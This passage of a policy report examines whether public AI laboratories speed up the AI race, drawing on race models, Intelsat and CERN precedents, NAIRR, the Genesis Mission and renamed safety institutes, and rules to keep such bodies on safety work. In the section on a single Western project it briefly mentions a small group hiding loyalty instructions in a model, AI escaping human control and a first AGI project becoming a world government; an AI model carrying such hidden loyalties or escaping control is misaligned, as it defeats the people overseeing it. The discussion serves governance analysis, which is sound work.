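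A state that is far behind usually gives up, and the risk is then often at its lowest. A state that is only a short distance behind is more dangerous. If it is hostile and could still win with cruder technology, it may gamble on that technology, and the leader may take more risks to finish before the gamble goes wrong. If the trailing state caught up, it would be more careful, because it could get the same performance from technology it understood better. In Armstrong's model, by contrast, a smaller gap between the top two never makes the winner safer.

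Safety research can also backfire in this model. In one example with fairly low enmity, both states hold back only if deploying the most powerful version carries a risk of more than about 20%. If research reduced that risk to 16%, both would deploy it at every stage, and the overall risk of disaster would rise. This doesn't happen when the rivals are so hostile that they would have deployed the technology anyway. Stafford and colleagues suggest that it is sometimes better to share safety results only once they reduce the risk substantially, which is awkward for a laboratory committed to open science.

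An experiment with a simplified race, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), offers similar evidence. It also calculates what happens when two players must each commit to always being safe or always being careless, and carelessness can wipe out their winnings. Both choose to be careless if the chance of that loss is below about 52%, and both choose to be safe if it is above 92%. In between, either outcome can last, because each player does best by copying the other. A public laboratory could matter most in this middle range, if companies believed that it would be careful and that their other rivals would follow.

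Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, ask when two profit-seeking firms would slow down without government help. In their model, safety knowledge advances at a steady rate, and there is no danger until the more capable firm gets ahead of that knowledge. When the danger is low, the firms race. When it is high, racing isn't stable, but restraint can be. At intermediate levels, either can happen. When the firms show restraint, the leader pauses once it is far enough ahead of safety knowledge, while the firm behind races to catch up. Faster safety progress makes restraint easier to sustain, which is an argument for a public laboratory that works on safety. But in the simplest version of the model, racing also remains a stable outcome no matter how fast safety knowledge advances.

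Armstrong and colleagues found that teams take more risks when they know each other's capabilities, but Fudenberg and Koh reach nearly the opposite conclusion. If firms can hide their newest models for a while, each can build a bigger lead before its rival notices, which makes restraint harder to maintain. The findings probably differ because of timing. Knowing a rival's capabilities encourages restraint when firms can respond to each other's moves, but increases risk-taking when their only possible response is to be less careful from the start. Frontier companies release models every few months, so Fudenberg and Koh's analysis, which allows repeated moves, seems closer to reality. If so, better public knowledge of what companies have built, including from outside evaluators, would do more to slow a race than another competitor would.

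A third model, in Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), uses an illustrative scenario in which three racing laboratories get through the most dangerous period of AI development in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If all three followed a common rule on how much compute to spend on making models more capable, that period would last 69 months and the risk would be about 4%. These figures depend heavily on the scenario, which Gan doesn't treat as a forecast. In the model, each laboratory races harder as more of them join, and if one adopts the common rule alone, its rivals slow down only part of the way. A cautious public laboratory would therefore have some influence on companies in this model, but much less than a rule that bound all of them.

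### At the frontier or behind it

A new laboratory adds the most risk if it is at the frontier. All three race models that allow more than two developers support this in most settings, and a laboratory strong enough to free Europe from American suppliers would also worry those suppliers. The effect might still be modest, because several companies are already close together and one more changes less than a second or third competitor would have. The companies might also ignore a laboratory that cannot legally sell its models, because it would take no revenue from them.

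A laboratory several generations behind is much less dangerous. EFAI looks like one, because a year of its planned compute would only match a commercial training run from about two years before the laboratory opens. Companies are unlikely to skip safety tests because of it. EFAI could still develop safety methods that work on larger models, though this becomes less certain the further it falls behind.

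A plan to catch up is most dangerous between these two positions. If the sponsors keep adding money, the laboratory will at some point be a capable laggard, which Stafford and colleagues think is the position most likely to lead to gambles. How likely it is to gamble depends on its sponsors' enmity, which could rise if ministers present second place as a national defeat. Planning either to stay behind and specialise or to join another developer would be safer.

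### Merging instead of adding

A merger leaves one fewer company in the race. Suppose the example with companies A and B also includes a foreign company with a capability of 1.1. While B is in the race, the foreign company makes no difference to the risk. If A and B merge and keep A's capability of 1.5, the merged company leads the foreign one by 0.4, and the risk falls from 70% to 60%. If pooling their chips raises their capability to 1.8, the risk is 30%. But if the foreign government responds by merging its own companies and reaches 1.7, the risk is 90%, which is higher than before A and B merged.

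Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) reaches a similarly divided view by argument alone. Forethought is a research group that studies how to prepare for very advanced AI, including artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match people at nearly all intellectual work. The paper agrees that one project would reduce racing between Western companies. But teams inside the project might still compete, and regulation could also slow separate companies down. Competition also has some safety benefits, since rivals look for faults in each other's systems and publish safety research to appear responsible.

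The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. Pooled compute could give the United States a longer lead and more time to pause, but a single project would probably be more bureaucratic and less innovative. Politicians who had justified the project as a way to beat China would also find it harder to stop at the crucial moment. China might merge its own projects or try harder to steal the model. A single project should be easier to protect from theft than several, but it would also be a more attractive target.

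Forethought's main objection to a single project is that it would concentrate power. With several companies, outsiders can buy advanced AI from whoever sells it, and rivals have the expertise and motive to expose wrongdoing. A single project would have less reason to sell its best models, and its staff would work closely with one government. A small group could hide instructions in a model to make it loyal to them, and few independent experts would be able to notice. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* raises the possibility that, if progress were fast enough, the first project to build AGI could effectively become a world government.

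A charter could require the project to license its models to competing companies, or restrict its right to lobby politicians. But Forethought points out that the project could abandon such rules more easily than a company can ignore its competitors, and says it has seen no plan that is nearly robust enough. Its best guess in 2024 was that a single Western project would do more harm than good, though it was very unsure. It reached this view partly because it thought AI was unlikely to escape human control. Someone who thinks that risk is high could accept the same arguments and still prefer a single project.

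### Intelsat as a model

An international project might limit the power of any one government. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) draws on the example of the organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. The United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia founded Intelsat in 1964. Members paid for the system, shared its returns and had free access to its inventions, while private companies won contracts to develop the technology. Each member's share of the vote depended on its use of the system, so the United States began with 60.1%, but important decisions also needed another 12.5% from other members.

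Intelsat's founders set it up quickly by signing an interim agreement and leaving the hardest questions until later. Its first satellite was in orbit the next year, and it covered the world by 1969. Under the permanent agreement of 1973, the American share of the vote could no longer exceed 40%. Intelsat kept a near-monopoly on international satellite communications for over a decade, then lost business to regional systems and undersea cables, and its members privatised it in 2001.

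Intelsat shows that allies can share control of a valuable technology without giving each country an equal vote. It is weaker evidence about AI because the American government controlled the rockets, whereas private companies own nearly all the chips, and because AI probably has more important military uses. A commenter on a forum copy of *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* also doubted that a project with many members could keep the technology from spreading.

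Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) turns the idea into a draft treaty. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and four countries essential to chip production (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany). All members would ban frontier training outside the project, which would hire one or more existing companies to develop its models. The United States would have 52% of the votes, but major decisions, such as whether to release a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and two-thirds of the founders. To prevent an American takeover, every founder would have a switch to shut down the data centres. Each would also hold part of an encrypted model, which nobody could unlock without two-thirds of the founders.

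The 2026 essay tentatively calls this the most desirable feasible option. Several governments would share control, so this is not a direct reversal of the 2024 view. The essay still lists abuse of power and worse decisions among the dangers. The United States could also decide most matters alone, and nobody has tested whether shutdown switches would stop a government with soldiers at the data centre.

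Such a merger also wouldn't slow AI down at first. The essay proposes training runs three to ten times as large as they would otherwise be, so that the project gets far enough ahead to pause later. Forethought admits this would accelerate AI and accepts that in exchange for more control. This trade only makes sense if the project does pause, and the people deciding whether to pause would have just spent an enormous amount of money to get ahead.

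### Other ways to speed up the race

A public laboratory could also speed up development without racing, by publishing research that its rivals use. If a leading company used the Apertus training design and saved 30% of its tokens, as the Swiss team did in its larger test, it would be like having 1.4 times as much compute. With frontier compute growing about fivefold a year, that would put the company less than three months ahead of schedule. The real gain is probably much smaller, since leading companies likely have similar methods of their own.

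Publication may help weaker companies more than the leader, because they have more to learn. If publication raised B's capability from 1.2 to 1.3 in the example, A's safety level would fall to 0.2 and the risk would rise from 70% to 80%. Gan finds that open publication slows the race in an ideal case where every laboratory publishes its discoveries at once, since none can then get ahead. That case is very different from one where a public laboratory publishes while companies keep their own discoveries secret.

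The owner of knowledge can also trade it for restraint, as long as it hasn't given that knowledge away. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a pact in which a country that is behind gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When the rewards for leading are high, the pact works only for some sizes of the gap between them. A laboratory could publish its safety methods and share its most useful capability research only with developers that accept limits, although that would conflict with most definitions of open science.

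Public demand for chips is too small to matter much so far. EFAI's planned hours equal less than 1% of the compute that OpenAI used at the end of 2025. Seven gigafactories with 100,000 chips each would matter more. While supply is limited, orders on that scale would take chips from other buyers, probably small ones. Later they could lead manufacturers to expand, leaving more chips for everyone. Forethought's treaty plan relies on this effect, with governments promising to buy huge numbers of chips in advance so that Nvidia and TSMC can invest with less uncertainty.

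Hiring by a public laboratory could slow the race or speed it up. A laboratory that recruits from leading companies slows them slightly, unless it takes mostly safety researchers, which may make those companies less careful. One that trains new researchers adds to the supply, and many of them will leave for better-paid private jobs. Companies that used public compute can also be bought by foreign companies, as Silo AI was. Nobody has measured how often such acquisitions happen or how much they speed up the buyers.

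Governments also react to each other's projects. In 1971, the Soviet Union set up Intersputnik as a rival to Intelsat, although it stayed small. The United States built an atomic bomb partly out of fear that Germany would build one. In 2022, Washington subsidised chip factories at home and tightened limits on exports to China, while Beijing continued to invest in Chinese chips. But most public AI projects are too far behind the leading companies to have changed the pace of frontier development, even if they have encouraged more governments to start their own.

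Matching can also end in cooperation. European governments considered threatening to build their own satellite system in the 1960s, realised they didn't have the technology, and negotiated places in Intelsat instead. Forethought suggests that America's allies could use a similar threat to get a say in an AGI project. On this view, a European laboratory could be valuable even if it never caught up, as long as it was strong enough to make Washington prefer a partner to a rival. However, a laboratory that strong would also be close to the position where Stafford and colleagues expect laggards to gamble.

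## How civic projects turn into state projects

How hard a public laboratory races depends on what its sponsors want, and their aims can change after it opens. The usual fear is that a public AI project founded to widen access to compute or study safety will drift into serving one state's competition with others. People who see this happening mostly cite politicians' speeches, which are weak evidence because a senator can present almost any funding request as a way to beat China.

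### Five steps

Mission drift of this kind would run roughly as follows:

1. **Civic aim.** A government sets up a project to serve researchers or the public. The founding law or plan records the aim.
2. **Security argument.** Sponsors claim that the project serves national security or a race with a rival, and win money that way. Proof has to link the argument to the money, for example through a budget line that appeared after a change of justification.
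3. **New rules.** The money brings nationality checks, vetting, classified work or a review of papers before publication. User agreements would show this.
4. **New users.** Defence agencies, contractors or favoured companies take a growing share of the hours. Allocation records would show it.
5. **Changed purpose.** Reviewers score proposals by their use to the state and turn down work that they once accepted. In the end, lawmakers may rewrite the charter to match.

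A project can stop at any step or go back. In 1958, a year after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, Congress passed the National Defense Education Act, which paid for student loans and for teaching in science and languages. Borrowers had to sign a statement that they did not support overthrowing the government. Several universities withdrew in protest, and Congress repealed the requirement in 1962. Although the defence argument had led to both the funding and the requirement, the program kept its purpose of lending to ordinary students.

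Speeches and laws are public, so anyone can check the early steps. Few programmes publish detailed allocation records, and even fewer publish the applications they rejected. Outsiders will therefore notice a change in language long before they can tell whether it affected allocations.

### NAIRR and the Genesis Mission

There was a security argument for NAIRR, the American scheme that gives researchers computing time, before it had any users. Congress ordered the plan for NAIRR in a law passed as part of the defence bill for 2021, and NSF, which runs the scheme, has had national defence among its purposes since Congress founded it in 1950. But the plan itself was civic. The task force that finished it in January 2023 put "democratizing" in the title and set four goals: to spur innovation, increase the diversity of talent, improve capacity and advance trustworthy AI.

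When NSF looked for an operator in September 2025, it listed four similar goals but replaced diversity with a larger AI workforce. It also justified NAIRR by the need to maintain "unchallenged U.S. leadership in AI". Dropping the diversity goal probably changed NAIRR's civic purpose more, and it had little to do with China. The Trump administration had been cancelling NSF grants that it thought too focused on diversity, including research on detecting deepfakes, according to Government Executive's *The National Science Foundation is building out the government's AI research infrastructure*.

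President Trump launched the Genesis Mission on 24 November 2025. In his executive order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (White House, 2025), he described a race for technological dominance and called for an effort comparable to the Manhattan Project, the secret wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. The Energy Department must combine its supercomputers, federal scientific data, AI models for particular sciences and robotic laboratories in one platform. The aim is to double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade (McKenzie, 2025).

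The Genesis order names manufacturing, biotechnology, critical materials, nuclear energy, quantum computing and chips as its subjects, and the project does not aim to build the most capable general model. The order provides no money, so the department depends on what Congress appropriates. It gave the department 270 days, until 21 August 2026, to try the platform on at least one problem. The White House's summary, *President Trump Launches the Genesis Mission to Accelerate AI for Scientific Discovery* (2025), compares the mission to Apollo, a civilian programme, and that comparison fits better.

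In September 2026, NSF announced the NAIRR Operations Center. Its deputy director, Ashley Atkins, said it was specifically aligned with Genesis, Bruch reports. But the dates are evidence against a drift from civic to state project, because NSF published its call for the centre 12 weeks before Trump signed the Genesis order and so can't have designed the centre for Genesis. The goals in the San Diego announcement match those in the call almost word for word, and NSF's own announcement stresses wider access and doesn't mention Genesis.

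The centre has good reason to use the phrase anyway. In the order, Trump told his science adviser to help agencies align their AI programmes with Genesis, and NSF will renew the centre's award only if renewal suits its priorities for NAIRR.

The senators who want to make NAIRR permanent also adapt their arguments to their audiences. In the Office of Senator Todd Young's *Young, Colleagues Introduce Bill to Advance AI Innovation, Reliability for Americans* (2026), Young argues that the United States can't cede leadership in AI to China. His fellow Republican Mike Rounds presents the bill as a way to carry out Trump's AI plan, while the Democrat Martin Heinrich stresses access and American workers. Daniel Colson of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, supports the bill because it could pay for research on keeping control of very capable systems, and he calls independent testing of models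 a national security imperative. Security arguments can therefore support either competition with China or work on AI safety. The bill's eligibility rules matter more than these statements, and they still favour universities, non-profits and small firms.

Real change would start with the access rules. NSF asked the centre's operator to set security requirements for users while emphasising openness, and it wanted leaders with experience in protecting research from theft and foreign interference. The requirements could include anything from stronger passwords to limits on foreign students.

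The Genesis rules are much stricter. The Energy Department must vet everyone who uses the platform, and outside partners must comply with classification and export controls. The department also contributes time on its computers to the NAIRR pilot. If it moved those computers onto the Genesis platform, university users might have to pass the vetting or go elsewhere. Some vetting would be sensible on a platform that combines AI with automated biology laboratories, but screening projects for danger is easier to defend than screening users by nationality. The Institute for Law & AI, a research group, sees Genesis as a chance to modernise the oversight of research that can both help and harm.

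Britain's AI Research Resource may have moved further in this direction, without any talk of a Manhattan Project. Its priority subjects, like those of Genesis, include materials, fusion, biology and quantum technologies. In three months of 2026, start-ups asked the state's venture fund for over eight times as many GPU-hours as the open call offered that year. If ministers met most of that demand, the resource would have new users on a larger scale than NAIRR does. Those users would be companies, though, and the aim would be economic growth.

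### Safety institutes with new names

Britain's testing institute had already turned from a national project into a civic one before it changed its name. It began in April 2023 as a taskforce with £100 million, partly to give Britain AI capabilities of its own. By November it was the AI Safety Institute, and the government wanted it to study everything from bias and misinformation to the loss of human control.

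In February 2025, Britain declined to sign the Paris AI summit's declaration on ethical and safe AI. According to Mobile World Live's *EC bets big on AI with €200B investment plan*, British officials complained that the text didn't adequately address the harder questions about national security. That week, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It would stop covering bias and freedom of speech and concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and crime. It would also set up a team with the Home Office, the interior ministry, to study criminal misuse.

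Kyle promised that the institute's work would not change, and its work on very capable AI mostly has not. Since the renaming, the institute has started the Alignment Project, its largest grant scheme, and it still tests leading models before release and studies how to keep control of them. But it dropped its work on bias, and the Ada Lovelace Institute objected. It did so because unfair hiring software is harder for ministers to describe as a security problem than the dangers of very capable AI.

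The American institute changed more. In June 2025, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Under voluntary agreements with companies, its staff still test whether models can help with cyberattacks or with biological or chemical weapons. Lutnick also told CAISI to assess the AI systems of rival countries and to guard against "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology. That autumn, CAISI published tests in which models from the Chinese company DeepSeek performed worse and were less secure than American ones. A safety body could reasonably run those tests, since anyone can download the models. Protecting a country's companies from other governments' rules is harder to justify as safety work, because some of those rules may make the products safer.

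In both countries, a newly elected government renamed an institute that its predecessor had founded and rewrote its remit on the same day. Neither case fits the idea of slow drift very well, since nobody offered the institutes security money that gradually brought in new rules and new users.

On 29 September 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" in documents other than laws, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026). In November the Pentagon's AI office became the Super Intelligence Office. Its programmes, tenders and partnerships continued as before, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026), which also mentions Marine Corps guidance that the new term covers the same technologies under the same rules. Anyone who measures drift by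 counting words will have to correct for this order, since American officials must now use a grander term for the same work.

### Europe's race

European leaders have mixed civic and competitive aims from the beginning. In February 2025, Ursula von der Leyen promised that the EU's investment plan would let all scientists and companies develop very large models, "not just the biggest". On 13 November 2026, EU leaders met in Dublin for their first strategic discussion of European AI models. They discussed dependence on foreign suppliers with Arthur Mensch, head of the AI company Mistral, and AI's effects on society with Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who warns about its dangers. António Costa, the president of the European Council, said public trust depends on clear oversight, according to InfoCom's *Η ΕΕ βάζει στο τραπέζι τη χρηματοδότηση ευρωπαϊκών μοντέλων AI* (2026).

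The tone in Paris less than three weeks later was more competitive. Macron said that Europe could win the race and wanted to, though he was closing a conference where eight industrial groups had announced joint projects, and the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) was only one item. The day before the conference, he had posted that Europe must secure its technological independence, but also that people would not adopt AI on a large scale without trust. Super Express reports that Dariusz Standerski, Poland's deputy minister for digital affairs, wants the next breakthroughs to be made in Europe as well as used there. Hürriyet Daily News describes EFAI simply as a collaboration to foster new start-ups.

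EFAI can't have drifted yet, because it has not opened and its founders gave competitive reasons for it on the first day. It is civic in its method, as a non-profit laboratory committed to open science. That could erode, because the founders have yet to reconcile open science with their plans for start-ups, as Libnanews points out. If the laboratory withholds a model, who still gets it will help show why. A model too dangerous to publish should be withheld from European start-ups as well as American ones. If European start-ups get it and foreign universities don't, the laboratory is protecting an advantage.

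Funding could push EFAI the same way when the five years of pledges run out. Costa expects the EU's next long-term budget to be decisive in paying for European AI, particularly through a new European Competitiveness Fund, and the leaders will return to the subject on 5 February 2027. The Brussels Times reports von der Leyen's estimate that technological sovereignty needs at least €500 billion of investment. A laboratory applying to the fund would probably have to show what it had done for European industry. Research on how models fail would be hard to justify that way unless a recent scandal had shown the need for it.

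### Whether security money helps civic users

Some defenders of public research think the security argument is what keeps civic resources going, and NAIRR is a decent example. The pilot was due to expire in January 2026, according to Government Executive. Trump's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, recommended an operations centre instead, and NSF found $35 million for one while it was cancelling other grants. In July 2026, NSF also announced $83 million for research data infrastructure, which the San Diego Supercomputer Center (2026) describes as aligned with Genesis. That makes $118 million for facilities that mainly serve universities. The money might have come anyway, since scientists had asked for such facilities for years, but a programme that the White House considers part of its own plan is surely harder to cut.

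Simple arithmetic shows when civic users gain from such a bargain. Suppose a programme gives all its hours to civic users. A security argument then multiplies its budget by *g*, and security users take a share *d* of the new total. Civic users have more hours than before if

*g* × (1 − *d*) > 1.

If a programme's budget doubles, researchers gain unless security work takes more than half of the new total, so the programme could shift a long way towards security users and still serve more researchers than before. If the budget grows by only 20%, a security share above about 17% leaves researchers worse off, even if the new users seem few.

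The formula leaves out who the civic users are. If the new rules excluded foreign students, the remaining researchers would each get more compute hours, but some of the best people in the field would get none. The formula also assumes that the money lasts, but a sponsor who pays for a race may lose interest once the race looks won or lost.

Safety research may benefit more from security funding than other civic work does. The British Treasury's extra money in 2026 went to an institute with "security" in its name, whose researchers can spend some of it on alignment. Finance ministries are easier to persuade to pay for protection against rogue agents and cyberattacks than for trustworthy AI in general.

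On the public record, the programmes' language has changed much more than their work. NAIRR has new slogans and a vague instruction on security, but neither NSF nor the operator reports a move towards military users. The British institute dropped one subject but kept its core work. CAISI is the one clear case of a safety body with a new duty that can conflict with its old one. This conclusion could be too generous, because programmes seldom publish the records that would reveal new users.

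### State projects that could absorb civic ones

A civic project could also lose its purpose by becoming part of a larger project. American politicians and advisers have proposed several of these, which differ in what they would let the state do.

| Project | Who would build the models | What the state would control | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Manhattan Project" for AI (2024) | Private companies under federal contracts | Money and priority for supplies | An advisory panel's recommendation |
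| Genesis Mission (2025) | National laboratories, with companies and universities | A scientific platform and access to it | Under way by executive order |
| Super Intelligence Force (2026) | Nobody | Coordination between agencies | Report due around 1 February 2027 |
| Shares in AI developers | The same companies as now | A shareholder's rights, which vary by deal | Talks reported, no stake in OpenAI or Anthropic |

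In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan panel that advises Congress, made its top recommendation a Manhattan Project-style programme dedicated to "racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence (AGI). Congress would give leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies multiyear contracts, and the defence secretary would give the things they need the highest priority rating in defence procurement. The state would have paid companies to run the programme without the public gaining any right to use the results.

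The priority rating could hurt civic projects even if their missions stayed the same. Suppliers must fill orders with the top rating before all others, so a university that had ordered the same chips for a public supercomputer would have to wait, possibly for years while chips were scarce. Eric Schmidt, formerly Google's chief executive, and two co-authors raised another objection in 2025, arguing that China would respond to an open attempt to gain such a lead, possibly with sabotage. A public laboratory that joined the effort would become a target too.

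The Super Intelligence Force is a committee, though it sounds like the start of a state project. Trump announced it on 4 October 2026 and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge. The other members named at the time were the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's technology chief and the head of the government's personnel office, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). None of the four comes from NSF or the Energy Department. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, according to the same article. It has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and recommend what the federal government should do, and it will not work as a research laboratory, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*.

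The force will also look at how companies report breaches, hacks and other AI incidents, which could help safety more than many research grants. Its contact at the Justice Department is a task force that coordinates prosecutions and other legal work on AI, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). Clayton believes that "the risk of not being first is high". If his report recommended that all federal compute serve the goal of being first, NAIRR would face pressure to change who gets its compute hours. Until he delivers the report, the force does not directly affect any civic programme.

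Government shareholding has gone further than either of these. The Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, counts federal stakes in 41 companies, taken without congressional approval, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies* lists 43 deals, on which the government has spent around $30 billion. The largest AI-related stake is in the chipmaker Intel. The government paid $8.9 billion for 9.9% of its shares and took no board seat.

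No such deal exists with a leading model developer. OpenAI has reportedly discussed giving the government a 5% stake (Abdullahi, 2026, *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*). According to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*, Trump answered "I might" when TIME asked about stakes in the two companies, and a source told Reuters in July that Anthropic had not discussed the idea with the administration. At the $1.4 trillion valuation OpenAI is seeking, 5% would be worth $70 billion, compared with roughly $41 billion for the government's Intel shares, according to Mint.

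A passive stake of that kind would make the state richer but would not make the company's AI public. Citizens would get no access to the models and no say over them. The government can negotiate for some control, as with its "golden share" in U.S. Steel, which lets it veto some corporate decisions. But a president would hold that power, and the public would have no way to use it.

In *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* (2026), S. Yash Kalash, a fellow at a Canadian governance think tank, argues that nationalisation usually begins with shares, subsidies and dependence on state contracts, and so has already begun. That definition is too broad to be very useful, because it would also cover a university that gets its chips through a public grant. His worry about conflicts of interest is more convincing, since CAISI would be testing the models of a company that its own government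 partly owned. He wants a separate fund to hold any stakes, with limited votes or none, and no relief for the companies from competition or liability law. NDTV reported that the Justice Department has been asking about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face. Meanwhile, according to CBS News, Trump has raised the idea of a government stake in Nvidia, and he personally holds tens of millions of dollars' worth of its shares. He has said that legal problems put him off, and House Democrats, who take control of the chamber in January, are likely to investigate the existing stakes.

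India may show how a compute programme leads to state ownership. Its government granted the start-up Sarvam compute to train its models, and Kalash cites reports that it could take a small stake in return. A stake would be fair to taxpayers, who would otherwise pay for a private company's growth without owning any of it. But it would also give the government a reason to favour Sarvam over its rivals when it next allocates chips.

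Kalash also suggests that a fund could spend its returns on public compute. If the US government held $70 billion of OpenAI shares and sold 1% of them each year, it would raise $700 million, more than 20 times what Congress set aside for the NAIRR pilot in 2026. No plausible security argument has ever brought NAIRR that much money. But researchers using the compute, including those whose job was to find faults in OpenAI's models, would then depend on OpenAI's share price.

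## Rules that could hold a public body to safety work

A sponsor can easily redirect a public AI body if all it takes is a ministerial letter, a budget cut or a new name. Binding rules make redirection slower and more visible. Seven are worth considering: a mission written into law or a treaty, a reserved share of compute for safety, independent allocation panels, multi-year funding, a limit on model capability, tiered publication, and an outside evaluator who can stop a training run. No public AI body has all seven, so most of the evidence on whether such rules work comes from physics, medicine and broadcasting.

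### The CERN Convention

Article II of the treaty that created CERN requires the laboratory to "have no concern with work for military requirements" and to publish its results or make them generally available. The publication rule reinforces the military ban, because a laboratory that has to publish is of little use for secret weapons work. Every member state must accept an amendment in writing, so a single government can block a change.

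CERN's ban on military work has held for more than 70 years, including most of the Cold War, when the laboratory also worked with Soviet physicists. Its openness about who may take part has held less well. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, CERN's member states let their cooperation agreement with Russia lapse in late 2024, which shut out several hundred scientists.

CERN's treaty took nearly five years to go from proposal to entry into force. In December 1949, an official read out a proposal by the French physicist Louis de Broglie at a conference in Lausanne. Eleven countries signed a provisional agreement in early 1952, the founders signed the Convention in July 1953, and it took effect in September 1954. Seifert puts the time at almost four and a half years, though he describes his informal history of CERN as a patchwork of inferences.

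Seifert also offers an explanation of why governments accepted the bargain. The United States wanted to bring West Germany into a European project and to slow the spread of nuclear weapons, and a laboratory with accelerators but no test reactors suited both aims. The Soviet Union was by then clearly on its way to a bomb, so the United States had less reason to guard nuclear secrets. Seifert credits most of the work to the Italian physicist Edoardo Amaldi, who spent years persuading other governments. Amaldi had turned down a chair in Chicago in 1946 because of the military secrecy there.

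The founding states also gave up very little. Britain and France could still do military research at home. Britain had tested an atomic bomb in October 1952, nine months before it signed the Convention, and France kept its own nuclear programme.

This bargain would be harder to copy for AI. CERN's founders could leave out dangerous reactors and keep useful accelerators, but a model that is good at repairing software is usually good at attacking it too. The nearest equivalent to leaving out the reactors would be a limit on how capable the laboratory's models may become.

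### A body that changed course by letter

The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, had much weaker protection. It opened in 2015 as a charity with purposes broad enough to include defence research, which it took up early on. In July 2025, Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, wrote to its chair asking the institute to focus on defence, national security and sovereign capabilities, and suggested that its longer-term funding could depend on the change. The institute agreed to do more of this work, and its chief executive left that autumn. It was already closing projects on online safety and health inequality, so the letter explains only part of what happened.

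The institute broke no rule, because its charter did not exclude the new priorities. Unlike CERN, it had no other member states that could object. It had a five-year government grant of £100 million, but a minister could still threaten the next one.

Centre for Future Generations' *Building CERN for AI* proposes a board of member states to protect the laboratory's mission. Two independent expert boards would review the laboratory's work in public, one for its mission and one for how it scales up and releases models. The states would keep final control, which is a weakness if the pressure to change course comes from them. Persuading seven governments to abandon the mission would still be harder than persuading one, provided that each can veto changes to it. The think tank wants the laboratory to move as quickly as a start-up. Vetoes would slow it down, but the members could limit them to changes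 in the mission and decide everything else by majority.

A strict clause can also confine a laboratory to outdated research. If its founders had limited it in 2015 to studying image recognition, it would now need every member's consent to study AI agents. Founders would do better to specify the purpose, such as finding out how AI systems fail and how to control them, and let the scientists choose the methods.

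### Hours, panels and budgets

A share of compute reserved for safety research gives researchers a claan on it even when ministers have other priorities. No large public compute programme reserves one, but American genetics has a close equivalent. In 1993, Congress required the government's genome research centre to spend at least 5% of its budget on the ethical and legal questions that the research raised. That rule outlasted the Human Genome Project, which ended in 2003. OpenAI promised a much larger share, a fifth of its compute, to one safety team, but according to press accounts it never came close to keeping that promise. The main difference is that Congress wrote the genome rule into law.

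The genome programme also shows a limit of reserved shares. Critics complained that the scholars it paid had little influence on policy or on the main project. Similarly, a safety team with its own compute hours can publish a worrying result that no one at the laboratory has to act on.

A reserved share could also go unused. If EFAI set aside 10% of its planned hours, or 10 million, but safety researchers applied for only 3 million and the rest returned to the general pool, safety work would get 3% of the total. This is likely in the first years, since few university groups have experience of training at scale. Carrying unused hours over to the next year would solve most of the problem, but in the meantime the programme would have to lend the hours to others or leave some chips idle.

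Independent panels of scientists from outside the government usually judge applications for grants and supercomputer time. Ministers can limit the panels' independence by writing the criteria, as they did when the British open call named six priority subjects and left out safety. Governments can also intervene after a panel has finished. In 2025, NSF cancelled more than a thousand grants that had already passed review, and that August President Trump ordered agencies to have political appointees check new awards. A rule that protects the choice of projects should therefore also say who can cancel an allocation and on what grounds.

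Panels are slow, and their members tend to favour work like their own. On an AI panel, people who build models may outnumber those who study how models fail. Reserving seats for safety researchers would help, but the field is so small that they would often be judging their friends' work.

The Centre for Future Generations argues in a separate submission that RAISE, the Commission's network for AI in science, should be legally independent of the Commission, partly so that it can pay competitive wages. Independence would also make it harder for a commissioner to redirect the compute hours, although the Commission would still hold much of the money.

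Multi-year funding lets a laboratory finish work that has gone out of fashion. The BBC has a charter that runs for about ten years, and no government has abolished its public mission in that time. But ministers froze the BBC's licence fee for two years from 2022, when inflation was high, which left it with the same duties and less money in real terms. A funding agreement therefore needs to set how payments rise with inflation as well as how long they last.

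EU budget rules make long-term funding promises difficult. The Commission has allocated €1 billion for the gigafactories and plans another €4 billion, but officials concede the €4 billion is uncertain until governments agree on the next long-term budget, according to Antena 3's *UE a lansat finanțarea de 30 de miliarde de euro*. A firm promise would require governments to keep paying for a laboratory even if it turned out badly. An independent review halfway through, with published criteria for closing the laboratory, would reduce that risk but expose the laboratory to political pressure again.

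### Ceilings, tiers and the power to stop

A capability ceiling would forbid a public laboratory to train models above a certain level. This would keep the laboratory from adding to the race, because leading companies would have no reason to speed up in response to it. The American government set a similar limit on virus research in October 2014, when it paused new funding for experiments that could make influenza, SARS or MERS more dangerous. It replaced the pause with case-by-case review in December 2017.

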